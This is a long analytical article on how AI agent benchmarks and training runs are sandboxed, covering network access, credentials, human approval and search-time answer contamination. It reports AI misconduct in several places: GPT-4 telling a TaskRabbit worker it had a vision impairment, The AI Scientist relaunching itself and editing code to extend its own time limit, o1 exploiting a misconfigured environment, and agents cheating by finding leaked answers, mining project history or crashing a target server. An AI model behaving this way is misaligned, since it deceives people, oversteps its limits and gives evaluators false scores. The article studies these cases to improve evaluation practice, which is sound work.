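OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, published in March 2023, describes tests by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluations team later became METR. ARC put GPT-4 in a simple loop that let the model run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then examined whether such a program, running on a cloud service with a small amount of money and an account with a language model provider, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and become more robust without human help. ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at this.

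OpenAI's description is only a few sentences long, but it covers credentials, which none of the five papers discusses. The agent had money and an account. The description is much vaguer about the network. In the card's best-known example, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. Running the model in a container or virtual machine would have made no difference to the worker, who was a real person.

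That December, ARC's team gave a fuller account in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). They built four agents and gave them 12 tasks, which ranged from searching a file system for a password to phishing a particular target. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In experiments like this, a closed network would remove much of what the researchers want to measure, so the protection has to come largely from a person who watches the agent and can stop it. Readers therefore need to know not only which sandbox was used but also whether that person approved each action beforehand or read the log afterwards.

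Auto-GPT, an open-source program that Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, gave ordinary users the same choice. The user typed a goal, and the program used GPT-4 or a cheaper model to plan and carry out the steps, including web searches and file operations. By default it asked for approval before each command. A "continuous mode" skipped the approvals, and the documentation warned that this mode was "potentially dangerous" and might run forever or do things the user would not normally authorise. A separate setting, off by default, controlled whether the agent could run shell commands on the user's machine.

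Auto-GPT's documentation was fairly good for a hobby project, and it covered execution in more detail than most of the research papers did. But approval works only if users read what they are approving, and Auto-GPT let them approve a batch of steps at once. If a study says only "we used Auto-GPT", readers can't tell whether anyone was monitoring what it did.

### Two meanings of "sandbox"

Testing agents on real email accounts, bank transfers or door locks is slow and risky, and building a convincing replica of each tool takes a lot of programming. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong et al., 2023) introduced ToolEmu, which uses GPT-4 to simulate the tools instead. GPT-4 receives a description of a tool and the agent's request, then writes a plausible response. If the agent asks to transfer money, for example, it reads a message reporting that the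 transfer went through, but no bank receives the request. ToolEmu then uses GPT-4 again to judge whether the agent behaved dangerously.

This let Ruan and colleagues cover 36 sets of tools and 144 test cases, including tools that did not yet exist in usable form. Even the safest agent they tested failed in 23.9% of cases, according to the automatic judge. Human reviewers thought that 68.8% of the failures found in the emulator would be real failures outside it.

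The emulator is a sandbox in the sense that the agent can do no damage in it, but unlike the sandbox for Codex, it runs no programs, so questions about its kernel or network policy don't apply. Readers instead need the name and version of the emulating model, its prompt, and some evidence that its made-up outputs resemble what the real tool would return.

That evidence matters more for some tools than for others. Gao and colleagues had tried something similar on a small scale, asking Codex to write a program and then state the program's result without an interpreter. Its score on GSM8K fell from 72.0% to 23.2%. Codex was a weaker model than GPT-4, and a believable email inbox is easier to invent than a correct sum. Still, an emulator can be good enough to show that an agent would send money to a stranger but unfit for measuring whether the agent's code works.

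## 2023 and 2024: benchmarks move into containers

Researchers need a real shell, a real database or a working website to measure whether an agent's commands work. From the summer of 2023, several groups built such environments and released them with their test questions. Their papers describe where actions run in much more detail than the papers on prompting did, but most of that detail is about how to reproduce the environment.

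### Two benchmarks with a Bash shell

*InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) turned existing sets of coding problems into interactive tasks. The model writes a command, the harness runs it in a Docker container, and the model reads the output before trying again. GPT-4 solved 9.1% of the database tasks in a single attempt and 73.7% with up to ten turns.

Yang and colleagues chose Docker because it provides "safe execution in virtual containers" and can install almost any software, and because a Dockerfile (the recipe for a container image) works on any machine with Docker. They discuss safety most explicitly in relation to capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They call containers "crucial" for these exercises because the necessary commands could irreversibly damage a real machine.

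The description of the environments doesn't include a network rule, but two details suggest that the containers were not offline. Agents in the Python environment could install packages from PyPI, the public index of Python software. In a worked capture-the-flag example, GPT-4 installed a forensics toolkit after a hint mentioned it. Those containers could therefore apparently contact a package server, directly or through a proxy, but it is unclear whether they could contact anything else.

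The harness restores the Bash file system before each task but not the databases, because none of the database tasks requires changing them. The model's account nevertheless has full privileges on every table, so a model could alter a table by mistake, and the change would persist for every later task in the same container. Yang and colleagues tested their environments by running the reference commands and confirming that they earned full marks, which checks the scoring but not the container's boundary.

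Two months later, *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models in eight environments, one of them also a Bash shell in an Ubuntu container. For each of the 144 test tasks in the shell environment, the harness creates a container and runs any setup script. The model then has up to eight turns and may run any valid command. One sample task is to make all the files in a directory read-only except the user's own.

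The danger is much the same as in InterCode, but Liu and colleagues give a different reason for isolation. They write that configuring so many environments by hand "can be arduous and may lead to conflicts". They packed the complicated ones into Docker images and gave each task its own worker process to keep the environments "isolated and free from conflicts". Isolation here means keeping one task's software from interfering with another's. Their description of the framework includes no network rule and no warning that an agent might damage the host. They tell researchers to mount a folder of code from the host into the container, which gives the container access to that folder.

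Liu and colleagues sorted every run into one of five outcomes. One of these, "invalid action", means that the model chose something outside the permitted set, not that it misbehaved. The shell permits almost any command, so one that deleted the wrong files would have counted as valid. In the shell, 0.9% of runs ended in an invalid action.

### WebArena's copies of websites

The recordings in World of Bits confined an agent to pages already captured. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) raised this objection to static environments in *WebArena* and built working websites instead. These were a shop with about 90,000 products, a forum with 127,390 posts copied from Reddit, a site for software projects and a system for managing an online store. They also added a map and an offline copy of Wikipedia from May 2023. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the 812 tasks, while people completed 78.24%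 of a sample of them.

WebArena hosts its own copies of websites so that experiments can be repeated. Live sites block automated visitors and change their content and settings, which would "obstruct a fair comparison across different systems over time". Each site comes as a Docker image that includes its database. To undo an agent's changes, a researcher deletes the container and starts a new one from the image, which takes between a few seconds and a minute.

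Self-hosting also protected other people, although Zhou and colleagues don't give this as a reason. Some tasks ask the agent to post a question on the forum or delete a supposed scammer's reviews. On the real sites, strangers would have seen the posts and had their reviews deleted.

WebArena's paper is unusually clear about credentials. The harness logs the agent in with stored cookies, and one account, a shop owner's, has full read and write access. The prompt also directs the model to a page that lists every account name and password. The agent could do little harm with these accounts because they exist only on the benchmark's copies of the websites.

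WebArena's network policy is harder to establish. One of the agent's actions is to open any address it types, and neither the description of the actions nor the appendix on delivering and resetting the sites includes a rule against outside addresses. One example in the prompt shows the map at openstreetmap.org, the real site's address, although the team hosted its own version. A reader couldn't tell from a log of that run alone which of the two the browser had contacted. The containers hold the websites, and the agent's browser is a separate program. A sentence such as "WebArena runs in Docker" therefore doesn't cover the browser, which is the part of the system that could reach outside sites.

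### SWE-bench before and after Docker

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects on GitHub for *SWE-bench*. The model receives a report and the project's code from before the fix, and must write a patch, a file listing changes to the code. The harness applies the patch and runs the project's tests.

In the original version, these tests ran in what Jimenez and colleagues call a "virtual environment". In Python, this is a separate set of installed packages, not a virtual machine. It keeps one project's packages from clashing with another's but doesn't limit what the code can read, delete or contact. In 2021, OpenAI had run the tests of open-source projects under gVisor because it considered their code untrusted. Jimenez and colleagues used popular, well-maintained projects, which lowers that risk, but they added patches written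 by a model.

Jimenez and colleagues made their own copy of every repository to keep the tasks repeatable, because a project's owner can rewrite its history and a task would become unusable if its starting point disappeared. The copies keep the full history, branches and tags, which can include the later commit that fixed the bug. They prevented a more obvious leak by leaving out of the problem statement any comments posted after work on the fix had begun.

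SWE-bench's developers originally expected environments built with conda, a package manager, to make results reproducible. In *Containerized Evaluation Harness* (June 2024), they wrote that in hindsight this was "underspecified". They had started specifying an exact version of each package in April, but results still varied with the type of computer and the user's settings, so they moved the whole harness into Docker.

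The SWE-bench changelog credits support from OpenAI's Preparedness team, which studies severe risks from AI models, but it states the purpose as "more reproducible evaluations". SWE-bench's *Docker Setup Guide* also says users will get consistent results across platforms, along with "isolated environments for each evaluation task". SWE-bench thus gained a real boundary between model-written code and the host because a lighter method had not produced reproducible scores.

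### What a reader can recover from a SWE-bench score

When a paper reports a SWE-bench score and says only that it used the official Docker harness, readers can still learn quite a lot about the environment from what the benchmark's developers and others have released. Epoch AI, a research group, published ready-made images for 2,290 of the benchmark's 2,294 tasks and reduced their total size to 67 GiB. Anyone can download an image and inspect its packages, files and project history.

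| What a reader wants to know | Where to look | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which code and which tests | The dataset, which has a starting commit and a test patch for each task | Very little |
| Which software was installed | The container image | Which image the authors used, unless they give its digest |
| What the tests could contact | The code that starts the container | Changes the authors made, and any firewall on their host |
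| Where the agent worked on the patch | The paper that reports the score | Everything, if the authors leave it out |
| What else the agent did | The agent's full logs | Everything, if the authors don't release them |

The last two rows matter most. The harness tests a finished patch, which an agent may have spent an hour writing in a different environment with its own tools, accounts and network policy. This hardly mattered in the original design, because a model could write a patch from text without running anything. Once researchers used the benchmark to test agents, the official harness covered only the final step, so the statement "we used the official Docker harness" no longer fully specified even where actions run.

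Even an image digest can't settle the network question, since the operator chooses the network setting when starting the container.

### Whole computers and practice targets

*OSWorld* (2024) extended the approach to whole desktop computers, with a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary applications. The underlying environment runs on virtual machines and supports several operating systems. A container on a Linux host could not have supported all of them, because it shares the host's kernel and so can't run Windows directly. An operator can also save the complete state of a virtual machine and restore it before the next task. OSWorld's developers advertise "reliable, reproducible setup and evaluation scripts", but virtual machines also isolate the agent more strongly than containers would. The choice of virtual machines therefore doesn't show whether the developers cared more about reproducibility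 or isolation.

Tests of hacking ability complicate the network policy. *Cybench* (2024) evaluates the cybersecurity capabilities and risks of language models using capture-the-flag exercises. In many such exercises, the agent has to attack a service on another machine. A suitable policy allows connections to the target and blocks all others. One author might describe this as "network access" and another as "no internet access", and both would be right. A list of the machines the agent can reach would be more useful than either phrase.

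### Repeatability was the usual reason

| Benchmark | Reason given for isolation | What the description reveals about the network |
|---|---|---|
| InterCode | "Safe execution" and reproducibility | Agents could install public packages |
| WebArena | "Fair comparison" over time | Sites hosted locally; agent could type any address |
| AgentBench | Environments "free from conflicts" | No rule in the account of the framework |
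| SWE-bench, from June 2024 | Consistent results across platforms | No rule among the reasons for the move |

Of the four benchmarks, only InterCode cited protection from harmful actions as a reason for using containers. Repeatability was the main reason for WebArena and SWE-bench, and InterCode cited it too. Liu and colleagues used containers in AgentBench mostly to spare researchers the work of installing eight incompatible environments. This is a small sample of well-known benchmarks, but it is hard to attribute the difference between InterCode and AgentBench to their tasks, since both gave models a Bash shell.

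A likely explanation is that an inconsistent score damages a benchmark for everyone who uses it, while a deleted folder takes one team an afternoon to fix. The models were also weak, and GPT-4 failed more than half of AgentBench's shell tasks, so the benchmark's developers may reasonably have thought a dangerous sequence of commands was unlikely.

Someone who adopts Docker to make a benchmark repeatable has no particular reason to turn off its default network access, so a container from this period may have been online.

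### Benchmarks that needed the live web

Some researchers wanted to measure abilities that they could not test on local copies of websites. For *GAIA*, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) wrote 466 questions that are simple for people but require a mix of reasoning, web browsing and other tool use. People answered 92% correctly, compared with 15% for GPT-4 with plugins. Mialon and colleagues published all the questions but withheld the answers to 300 of them for a public leaderboard.

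*AIOS* (2024), a paper on software for running agents, points out that GAIA deliberately avoids questions that require web interactions such as uploading files and posting comments. This makes harm less likely, but it limits only the questions, so an agent with a full browser can still post a comment while looking for an answer. Each research team chooses the browser and its permissions, so a GAIA score needs to come with a description of both.

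The live web also makes the score harder to repeat. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) treats GAIA as a natural test for statistical methods because an agent's correctness is "inherently stochastic across runs for the same question". Some questions specify a source to reduce the problem. One refers to the 2022 version of Wikipedia, but another asks for a figure from Wikipedia's page on the Moon without giving a date. If a question is run many times in one afternoon, the error bars measure only the variation on that afternoon. They won't reflect an edit to the page the following year, which may shift every later run in the same direction.

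Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, compared an agent's performance on stored web pages and live sites. The agent, SeeAct, chooses its actions from screenshots. With the best automatic method for finding the right button, it completed 3.3% of 90 tasks on the stored pages and 37.8% of the same tasks on the live sites. Much of the gap arose because the stored version accepted only one recorded route to each goal, so a sensible alternative counted as a failure. WebArena's working copies avoid this problem, but nobody could build copies of every site an agent might visit.

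Zheng and colleagues relied on people rather than a sandbox to protect the live sites. They used only tasks that required no login, and a person watched for actions such as placing an order or changing a user's profile. In their impact statement, they report that agents could generate harmful actions and that they "manually validated the safety of all the actions before execution", which is a much stronger safeguard than reading the log afterwards.

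A patient person could also check every action at this scale. When people carried out the same 90 tasks, 37 took up to four actions, 35 took five to nine, and 18 took ten to eighteen. An agent that needed a similar number of steps would produce roughly 400 to 800 actions in one pass through the tasks.

Zheng and colleagues don't report how many actions the checkers refused, what those actions were or whether a refusal counted as a failed task. People were already examining each action, so counting the refusals would have taken almost no extra work. Zheng and colleagues are more open about repeatability, explaining that they changed the dates in tasks such as flight bookings and replaced tasks that had stopped working because a site had changed. Anyone who repeats the experiment will have to make similar changes, so the test will be slightly different.

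### The AI Scientist describes its own weak sandbox

In August 2024, *The AI Scientist* (Lu et al., 2024) described a system with far more freedom, developed by researchers at Sakana AI in Tokyo and the universities of Oxford and British Columbia. It used language models to propose machine learning ideas, edit the experiment code, run it and write up the results, for about $15 per paper. Because the system could change the program before running it, its developers could not know in advance what would run on their machine.

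Lu and colleagues state in the limitations section that their implementation has "minimal direct sandboxing in the code" and describe what happened as a result. In one run, the system wrote code that relaunched itself, and the number of Python processes kept growing until a person intervened. In another, it saved a copy of the model after every update, using nearly a terabyte of storage. Sometimes, when an experiment ran past its time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. It also occasionally imported Python libraries that the researchers did not recognise.

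They recommend running the system under "strict sandboxing", with containers, limits on storage, and no internet access except to Semantic Scholar, a search service for academic papers. A storage limit would have stopped the terabyte of saved models. A container would have stopped the growth in processes only if its operator had also capped their number. A container is little help in enforcing the time limit if the system can edit the file that sets it, so the timer has to run outside the container.

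Lu and colleagues also describe a benefit of the missing guardrails. They had forgotten to create a results folder in one experiment template, and the system found and fixed the error in every run that produced a paper. This is a weak argument against sandboxing, because a strict sandbox could also have let the system edit the experiment's files, and the fix did not require unlimited processes or storage.

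The account is valuable mainly because it reports what unintended actions Lu and colleagues saw, which almost no other paper of the period did. It would have been better with numbers. The results tables cover 616 ideas and 290 completed papers, but the paper describes the behaviours only as happening "in one run", "in some cases" or "occasionally", so a reader can't calculate how common any of them was. Lu and colleagues did release the run files and logs, so someone else could try to count them. That year, OpenAI's system card for o1 similarly disclosed that the model had exploited a misconfigured test environment during a security exercise.

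Later descriptions can make an environment sound safer than it was. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the story of the time limits and describes the system as running in a "controlled sandbox environment with hardcoded time limits". The two accounts may describe the same setup, since "sandbox" could mean only a working folder and a timer. But a reader who saw only the 2026 version would expect much stronger isolation than Lu and colleagues reported at the time. The system's own papers are even less reliable here. According to Lu and colleagues, it frequently invented facts, including the hardware on which its experiments had run.

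## 2025 and 2026: internet access and the validity of scores

Many benchmarks are on public websites along with their answers, because researchers need both to run the test, though most of GAIA's answers are private. An agent that can search the web may find a test question and copy the answer instead of solving the problem. Its score then depends partly on the network policy, which papers up to 2024 often did not report.

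Search-time contamination occurs when an agent finds test questions and their answers online during an evaluation. It differs from the older problem of answers getting into a model's training data. A developer can avoid that problem by testing on questions published after training ended, but an agent can find new questions online as easily as old ones.

### Scale AI's test of three search agents

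Researchers at Scale AI, a company that sells training data and runs evaluations, were the first to name and measure the problem. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three of Perplexity's search agents with their default settings. They used Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions; SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions; and GPQA, graduate-level science questions that they asked four times each. They logged every web address the agents retrieved and counted a question as contaminated if any address was on Hugging Face and contained the benchmark's name.

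| Benchmark | Contaminated, by agent | Accuracy on contaminated questions compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| HLE | 3.36% to 3.44% | Over 10 points higher for Sonar Pro, 20 for Sonar Deep Research |
| SimpleQA | 0.99% to 1.20% | About 7 points higher for two agents, 1.3 for Sonar Deep Research |
| GPQA | 1.90% to 4.15% | No higher, and sometimes lower |

HLE and GPQA were already "gated" on Hugging Face, so users had to request access, but the agents found ungated copies that other people had uploaded. Some of those people had also removed the canary string, a marker that developers use to filter test questions out of training data.

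The contaminated questions may have been easier, so the table doesn't prove that copying caused the accuracy gaps. Han and colleagues therefore blocked Hugging Face and asked the same agents the same questions again. Accuracy on the contaminated questions fell by about 15%. This is much better evidence that copying had raised the scores, since only the access had changed.

The 15% drop applies to only about 3.4% of the questions. If the drop is in percentage points, it lowers the full HLE score by 0.034 × 15, or about half a point. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, omits this qualification in the *Background* to its work on cheating, where it writes that blocking Hugging Face cut performance by about 15%. A reader who took that as the effect on the full score would overestimate it about thirtyfold.

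The half-point difference reflects blocking only one website, Hugging Face. Han and colleagues also ran the agents without search, and with search limited to pages dated before each benchmark's release. Search roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's score on HLE, and blocking Hugging Face removed only a little of that gain. The date limit also lowered the HLE and SimpleQA scores, though they stayed well above the scores without search. This limit can't cleanly separate leaked answers from ordinary useful sources, because the later pages may have included both and many pages lack the information the date filter relied on.

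The detection method misses answers on sites other than Hugging Face, such as blogs and forums. For HLE, it can also flag unrelated datasets, because it accepts any Hugging Face address containing "hle", including one with the word "athletes". Han and colleagues acknowledge the narrow coverage and call their results preliminary.

The researchers also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link. The researchers suspect that those agents' search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. If so, a leak can help one company's agent and not another's because of differences in their search tools rather than in their models' reasoning.

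### How 3 percent can change a ranking

The effect of a leak on a score is easy to calculate:

change in score = f × (a − b)

Here f is the share of questions whose answers the agent finds, a is its accuracy on those questions, and b is the accuracy it would have had on them without finding the answers.

In an invented example, a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 30 of which (3%) have answers online. Without web access, agent A solves 12 of those 30 and 388 of the other 970, scoring 40.0%. Agent B also solves 12 of the 30 but 398 of the others, scoring 41.0%. Both agents then get web access. A finds and copies all 30 answers, but B's search tool can't read the pages that contain them.

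| Invented example | Unaided | With web access |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 400 correct, 40.0% | 418 correct, 41.8% |
| Agent B | 410 correct, 41.0% | 410 correct, 41.0% |

A moves ahead of B without solving any more problems. If both agents had copied all 30 answers, each would have gained 1.8 points and B would still lead. A leak distorts rankings most when agents differ in how often they find it, or in how many of the leaked problems they could not solve without it.

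This example assumes perfect copying. With the 15-point effect that Han and colleagues measured, A would gain about 0.45 points and remain behind. They argue that 3% can be decisive on HLE, where OpenAI's o3 led its o4-mini by only 2.2 points. The effect they measured from Hugging Face alone would have closed less than a quarter of that gap, so their argument about HLE depends on smaller gaps between models or on leaks from other sources.

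### Finding a page is not the same as gaining from it

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for contamination beyond Hugging Face. They ran an open research agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, on six medical benchmarks and examined what it retrieved. They distinguished between search results that only list a suspicious address, pages that contain the test question, and pages that contain both the question and its answer. A language model judged whether the answer was present. On one benchmark, where people had independently labelled the cases, the model found 83.3% of the true cases and produced no false positives.

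A suspicious web address in the agent's search results was a poor sign of cheating. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, the agent scored 88.0% when one appeared and 92.8% when none did, perhaps because it searched longer on questions it found hard. When it retrieved the answer, its accuracy was usually far above average. On MedMCQA, drawn from Indian medical entrance exams, it found explicit answers to nearly a quarter of the questions.

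Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4% on a 149-question subset of HLE. That figure matches the gap between the agent's score on the whole subset (24.8%) and its score on questions with no suspicious address (20.8%). But their detector found explicit answers for only three of the 149 questions, which could account for two points at most. The rest of the gap could come from leaks the detector missed, or from a difference in difficulty, which Wang and colleagues assume is small.

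In a more extreme case, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited a page containing both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without. In the formula, f was very large but a − b was tiny, because the model could already answer nearly everything. On a harder benchmark, the same exposure could invalidate the result. Readers therefore need to know both how often an agent saw leaked answers and how much seeing them changed its accuracy.

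Some retrieved answers are also legitimate, since a search tool is meant to find pages that explain a subject. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that an ordinary web search on 513 questions from MMLU, a broad academic test, returned the correct answer for 25.3% of them. Only 13.8% of the questions had results that also repeated a substantial part of the question's wording. The other pages with correct answers may just have explained the subject.

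### Answers inside the SWE-bench environments

Agents can sometimes find answers without internet access. In 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that engineers had checked, found agents searching the version history in the benchmark's copies of projects for later code changes, which could include the fix.

SWE-bench's developers had written code to hide the later history and believed it was sufficient, but it was not, and they patched it after the leak was discovered. Blocking the network would not have prevented this leak, because the answer was already in the sandbox.

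To investigate, outsiders needed agents' logs as well as final scores, and SWE-bench's repository hosts those logs for entries on its leaderboard. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, people used the logs to assess how the loophole had affected published results.

### What CAISI found in its own logs

CAISI reported on its own evaluations in late 2025. In their summary of the work, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it works in practice, in a way that invalidates the measurement. Under this definition, a model can cheat without breaking a stated rule or understanding that it is doing something wrong.

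CAISI used language models to search old transcripts for cheating, and people confirmed each successful case. On Cybench's capture-the-flag exercises, GPT-5 found solutions in online write-ups three times and o3 once. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 looked up a newer version of the project's code in two of 498 tasks. Claude Opus 4 viewed some later changes in the project history, but none that CAISI identified as the official fix. Models cheated by finding answers in 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs and 0.1% of its SWE-bench Verified logs. Hamin and Edelman present both percentages as lower bounds.

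The 0.1% is an average over five models, each of which attempted the 498 tasks once. Both cases came from o3, so its rate was 0.4% and the other four models' rates were zero. Even 0.4% is small, but the average doesn't show the difference between models, which is what matters when comparing them.

A closed network would not have prevented two of the problems CAISI found in its logs. The highest rate was on an internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws. In 4.8% of those logs, an agent succeeded by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Agents also found a Cybench solution in a configuration file left in the environment.

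### Anthropic's corrections to BrowseComp

BrowseComp, a benchmark from OpenAI, has 1,266 questions that require an agent to search the web for hard-to-find facts. Running it offline would defeat its purpose, so users have to remove leaked answers while keeping the rest of the web accessible.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how this can go wrong and how a developer can put it right. Anthropic published the card in February. In March it ran an improved detector over the BrowseComp transcripts and lowered two scores:

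| Configuration | Cases flagged | What Anthropic did | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several agents working together | 11 | Blocked the leaks and ran the questions again; 8 were still correct | 86.81% to 86.57% |
| Best single agent | 3 more than before | Marked them wrong without another attempt | 83.97% to 83.73% |

Both scores fell by the same amount because each lost three correct answers out of 1,266, but the methods used to adjust them are not equivalent. If Anthropic had marked all 11 multi-agent answers wrong, that score would have been about 85.9%. Rerunning the questions is fairer, since an agent that came across a leak by chance might have solved the problem anyway, and here it usually did. Anthropic explains which method it used for each score, so readers can do this calculation.

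The corrections are small, but Anthropic could make them only because it had kept the transcripts and was willing to reopen a published result. It had already lowered an HLE score from 53.1% to 53.0% in February, after finding three more cases. The BrowseComp correction is incomplete because Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent configuration.

### How the remedies compare

For HLE, Anthropic blocked certain web addresses in its search and page-fetching tools, then had another Claude model review every transcript. People checked the flagged transcripts and scored confirmed cases as incorrect. An appendix prints the full blocklist, whose 27 patterns cover all of Hugging Face, several sites for sharing coursework, and individual pages such as one post on X and one Hacker News discussion.

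As the single-page entries show, a blocklist can cover only the leaks somebody already knows about. The whole-site entries also remove legitimate sources. Publishing the list lets other researchers repeat the test and point out gaps, but it also shows anyone who wants to cheat where to look. On balance, publishing it is worth that risk, because an unpublished list can't be checked or reused.

PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce published machine learning papers, also lets agents browse the web, except for addresses on a blocklist. Otherwise, an agent could simply download an existing implementation of the paper. It could still find a copy at an unlisted address, so readers need to know whether anyone also checked the logs.

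*Agent2World* (2025) relies on such a check. It describes a system that writes simulated environments as code, helped by an agent that searches the web. After the runs, the researchers compared everything this agent had retrieved with the reference solutions, looking for any shared sequence of ten tokens (words or similar pieces of text). They found none in 32 cases from one benchmark and 18 from another. In 2021, WebGPT's harness had used a ten-word match to block pages. Checking afterwards leaves the web open and lets the paper report how many matches it found, but it still misses rewritten solutions.

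*Benchmarking LLM Abilities on Postdoc-Level Natural Science Problems* (Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues, 2026) presents STEMBENCH, a benchmark of twelve research problems from particle physics, astrophysics and neuroscience. Agents work in containers with networking disabled, because access "would turn problems with published solutions into retrieval exercises." All packages are installed beforehand, the data files are read-only, and the answers never enter the sandbox.

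That reason applies especially to STEMBENCH. Each problem comes with an expert score, which the researchers obtained by reproducing a published method. An agent with web access could look up that method and match the expert by following it. On seven of the twelve problems, at least one model's average score beat the expert's. The closed network makes that result much more convincing, although the models could still have memorized the methods during training.

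An allowlist is a compromise between these approaches. CAISI now runs coding evaluations fully offline, but its cybersecurity evaluations allow package installation and certain approved domains. Cursor, which makes the coding tool of the same name, built a stricter harness for two SWE-bench variants. The harness deletes the project's history before the agent starts and restores it for scoring, and a proxy lets the agent contact only package registries. Cursor calls the proxy a "best-effort control", which is a sensible description because o3 had used a package manager to get newer code in CAISI's tests.

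Even a short list of reputable sources can contain a benchmark's answers. Wang and colleagues tested Valyu, a research agent that appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed. Its leakage rate was 0% on MedQA but 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

A benchmark's developers can also write questions too new to have leaked. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) uses facts from the previous 90 days. The Decoder reports that models scored about 25 to 40 points lower on it than on BrowseComp, while people found the two about equally hard. The gap is mainly evidence that models had been answering BrowseComp questions from memory, not that they had found leaked answers. Fresh questions reduce both problems for a while, but they have to be replaced constantly, so scores from different months come from different tests.

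| Remedy | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Anthropic on HLE | Unlisted copies of the answers |
| Checking logs afterwards | *Agent2World* | Reworded answers |
| Allowlist or package proxy | CAISI's cybersecurity tests, Cursor | Answers on permitted sites |
| No network | STEMBENCH, CAISI's coding tests | Answers left in the sandbox or remembered from training |
| New questions | *LiveBrowseComp* | Answers spread as the questions age |

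### The case for leaving the web open

People who use agents usually let them search, just as programmers look things up. An agent that can't read a library's documentation may fail at a task it would handle easily in practice. In a test of dangerous abilities, such failures could make a model look safer than it is. CAISI acknowledges that full internet access is sometimes necessary, or is the most realistic way to measure the best a model can do. In its logs, agents mostly used the internet to install packages, but on cybersecurity tasks they also consulted documentation and a public database of factored numbers.

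This is a good argument for giving agents web access, but not for giving them the answers. When someone asks an agent to fix a new bug, the fixed code doesn't exist yet. A benchmark that uses old bugs and allows open access therefore puts the agent in a situation its users will rarely be in. Cursor says its restrictions are needed only for tests built from public repositories. It prefers tests built from private ones, where agents can keep the tools they would have in normal use.

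When researchers have neither new nor private questions, they have to choose between giving a model realistic tools and keeping the answers out of its reach. Either choice can be reasonable, but the resulting scores come from different tests, so researchers have to report the network policy with the score. CAISI, for example, had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and it discovered the difference by reading those evaluators' transcripts. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify either setting. CAISI now recommends that benchmark developers publish the access an agent should have and the rules its prompt should include.

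Anthropic's system card lists every blocked address for HLE. Its SWE-bench section reports a score of 80.84% on the Verified version and gives the number of trials and the sampling settings, but does not mention network access or later project history.

### Memory, processors and time

The same card has a similar gap in its account of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks from researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute. Anthropic ran each task 15 times. It names the harness, the type of cloud machine and the region of the data centre, and it published the code that connects its setup to Harbor. In the card, Anthropic describes each task's container as "isolated" but gives no network rule, so a reader would have to look for one in the Harbor task files and the published code.

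Anthropic is much more informative about computing resources. It guaranteed each task the resources that Terminal-Bench specifies and let it use up to three times as much before the system stopped it. It kept the benchmark's time limits unchanged. These settings can decide whether an agent passes, since a correct program may fail for lack of memory, as OpenAI had warned HumanEval's users. A team that treated the specified amount as a hard maximum would be running a somewhat harder test under the same name. Anthropic also spread its runs over three batches at different times, to reduce the effect of changing conditions. (The harness matters as well: GPT-5.2-Codex scored 57.5% with one and 64.7% with another.)

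STEMBENCH limited each run to one hour of wall-clock time, including time spent waiting for the model's provider to respond. DeepSeek V4 Pro reached the limit in 15 of 36 runs, MiMo V2.5 in 14, and Gemini 3.7 Flash in two. A slow connection could therefore lower a model's score. Avanesyan and colleagues don't estimate how much the slower models would have gained from more time, and they describe their scores as measuring capability under a fixed time budget. They also warn against comparing the main results with those of an earlier pilot, partly because they had since fixed a problem with the containers' access to GPUs.

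## 2025 and 2026: what reports on training agents say about sandboxes

An evaluation may run an agent a few hundred times. Training it by reinforcement learning takes far more runs, because the model learns from its own attempts, each of which a program scores. If the task is to fix a bug in a real project, every attempt needs its own copy of the project.

### Why training needs thousands of sandboxes

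*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Amazon built to supply these copies. For each attempt, the system creates a sandbox from the task's container image, and the agent works there over many turns. The trainer then extracts the agent's patch and tests it in a second sandbox made from the same image. The test results become the reward. The algorithm learns from groups of attempts at the same task, so many sandboxes have to exist at the same time.

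Sandboxes also have to stay open while idle, because the next command depends on the files and processes already there. In the runs that Yan and colleagues sampled, a sandbox was idle for 74% to 91% of its lifetime while the model generated its next action. Keeping the GPUs busy therefore requires keeping many half-finished attempts open at once. Between 3 and 17 October 2026, Amazon created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs, or about 26,000 per run.

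### Rare events over millions of runs

Suppose each run has a chance p of producing some unintended action, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs all pass without one is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

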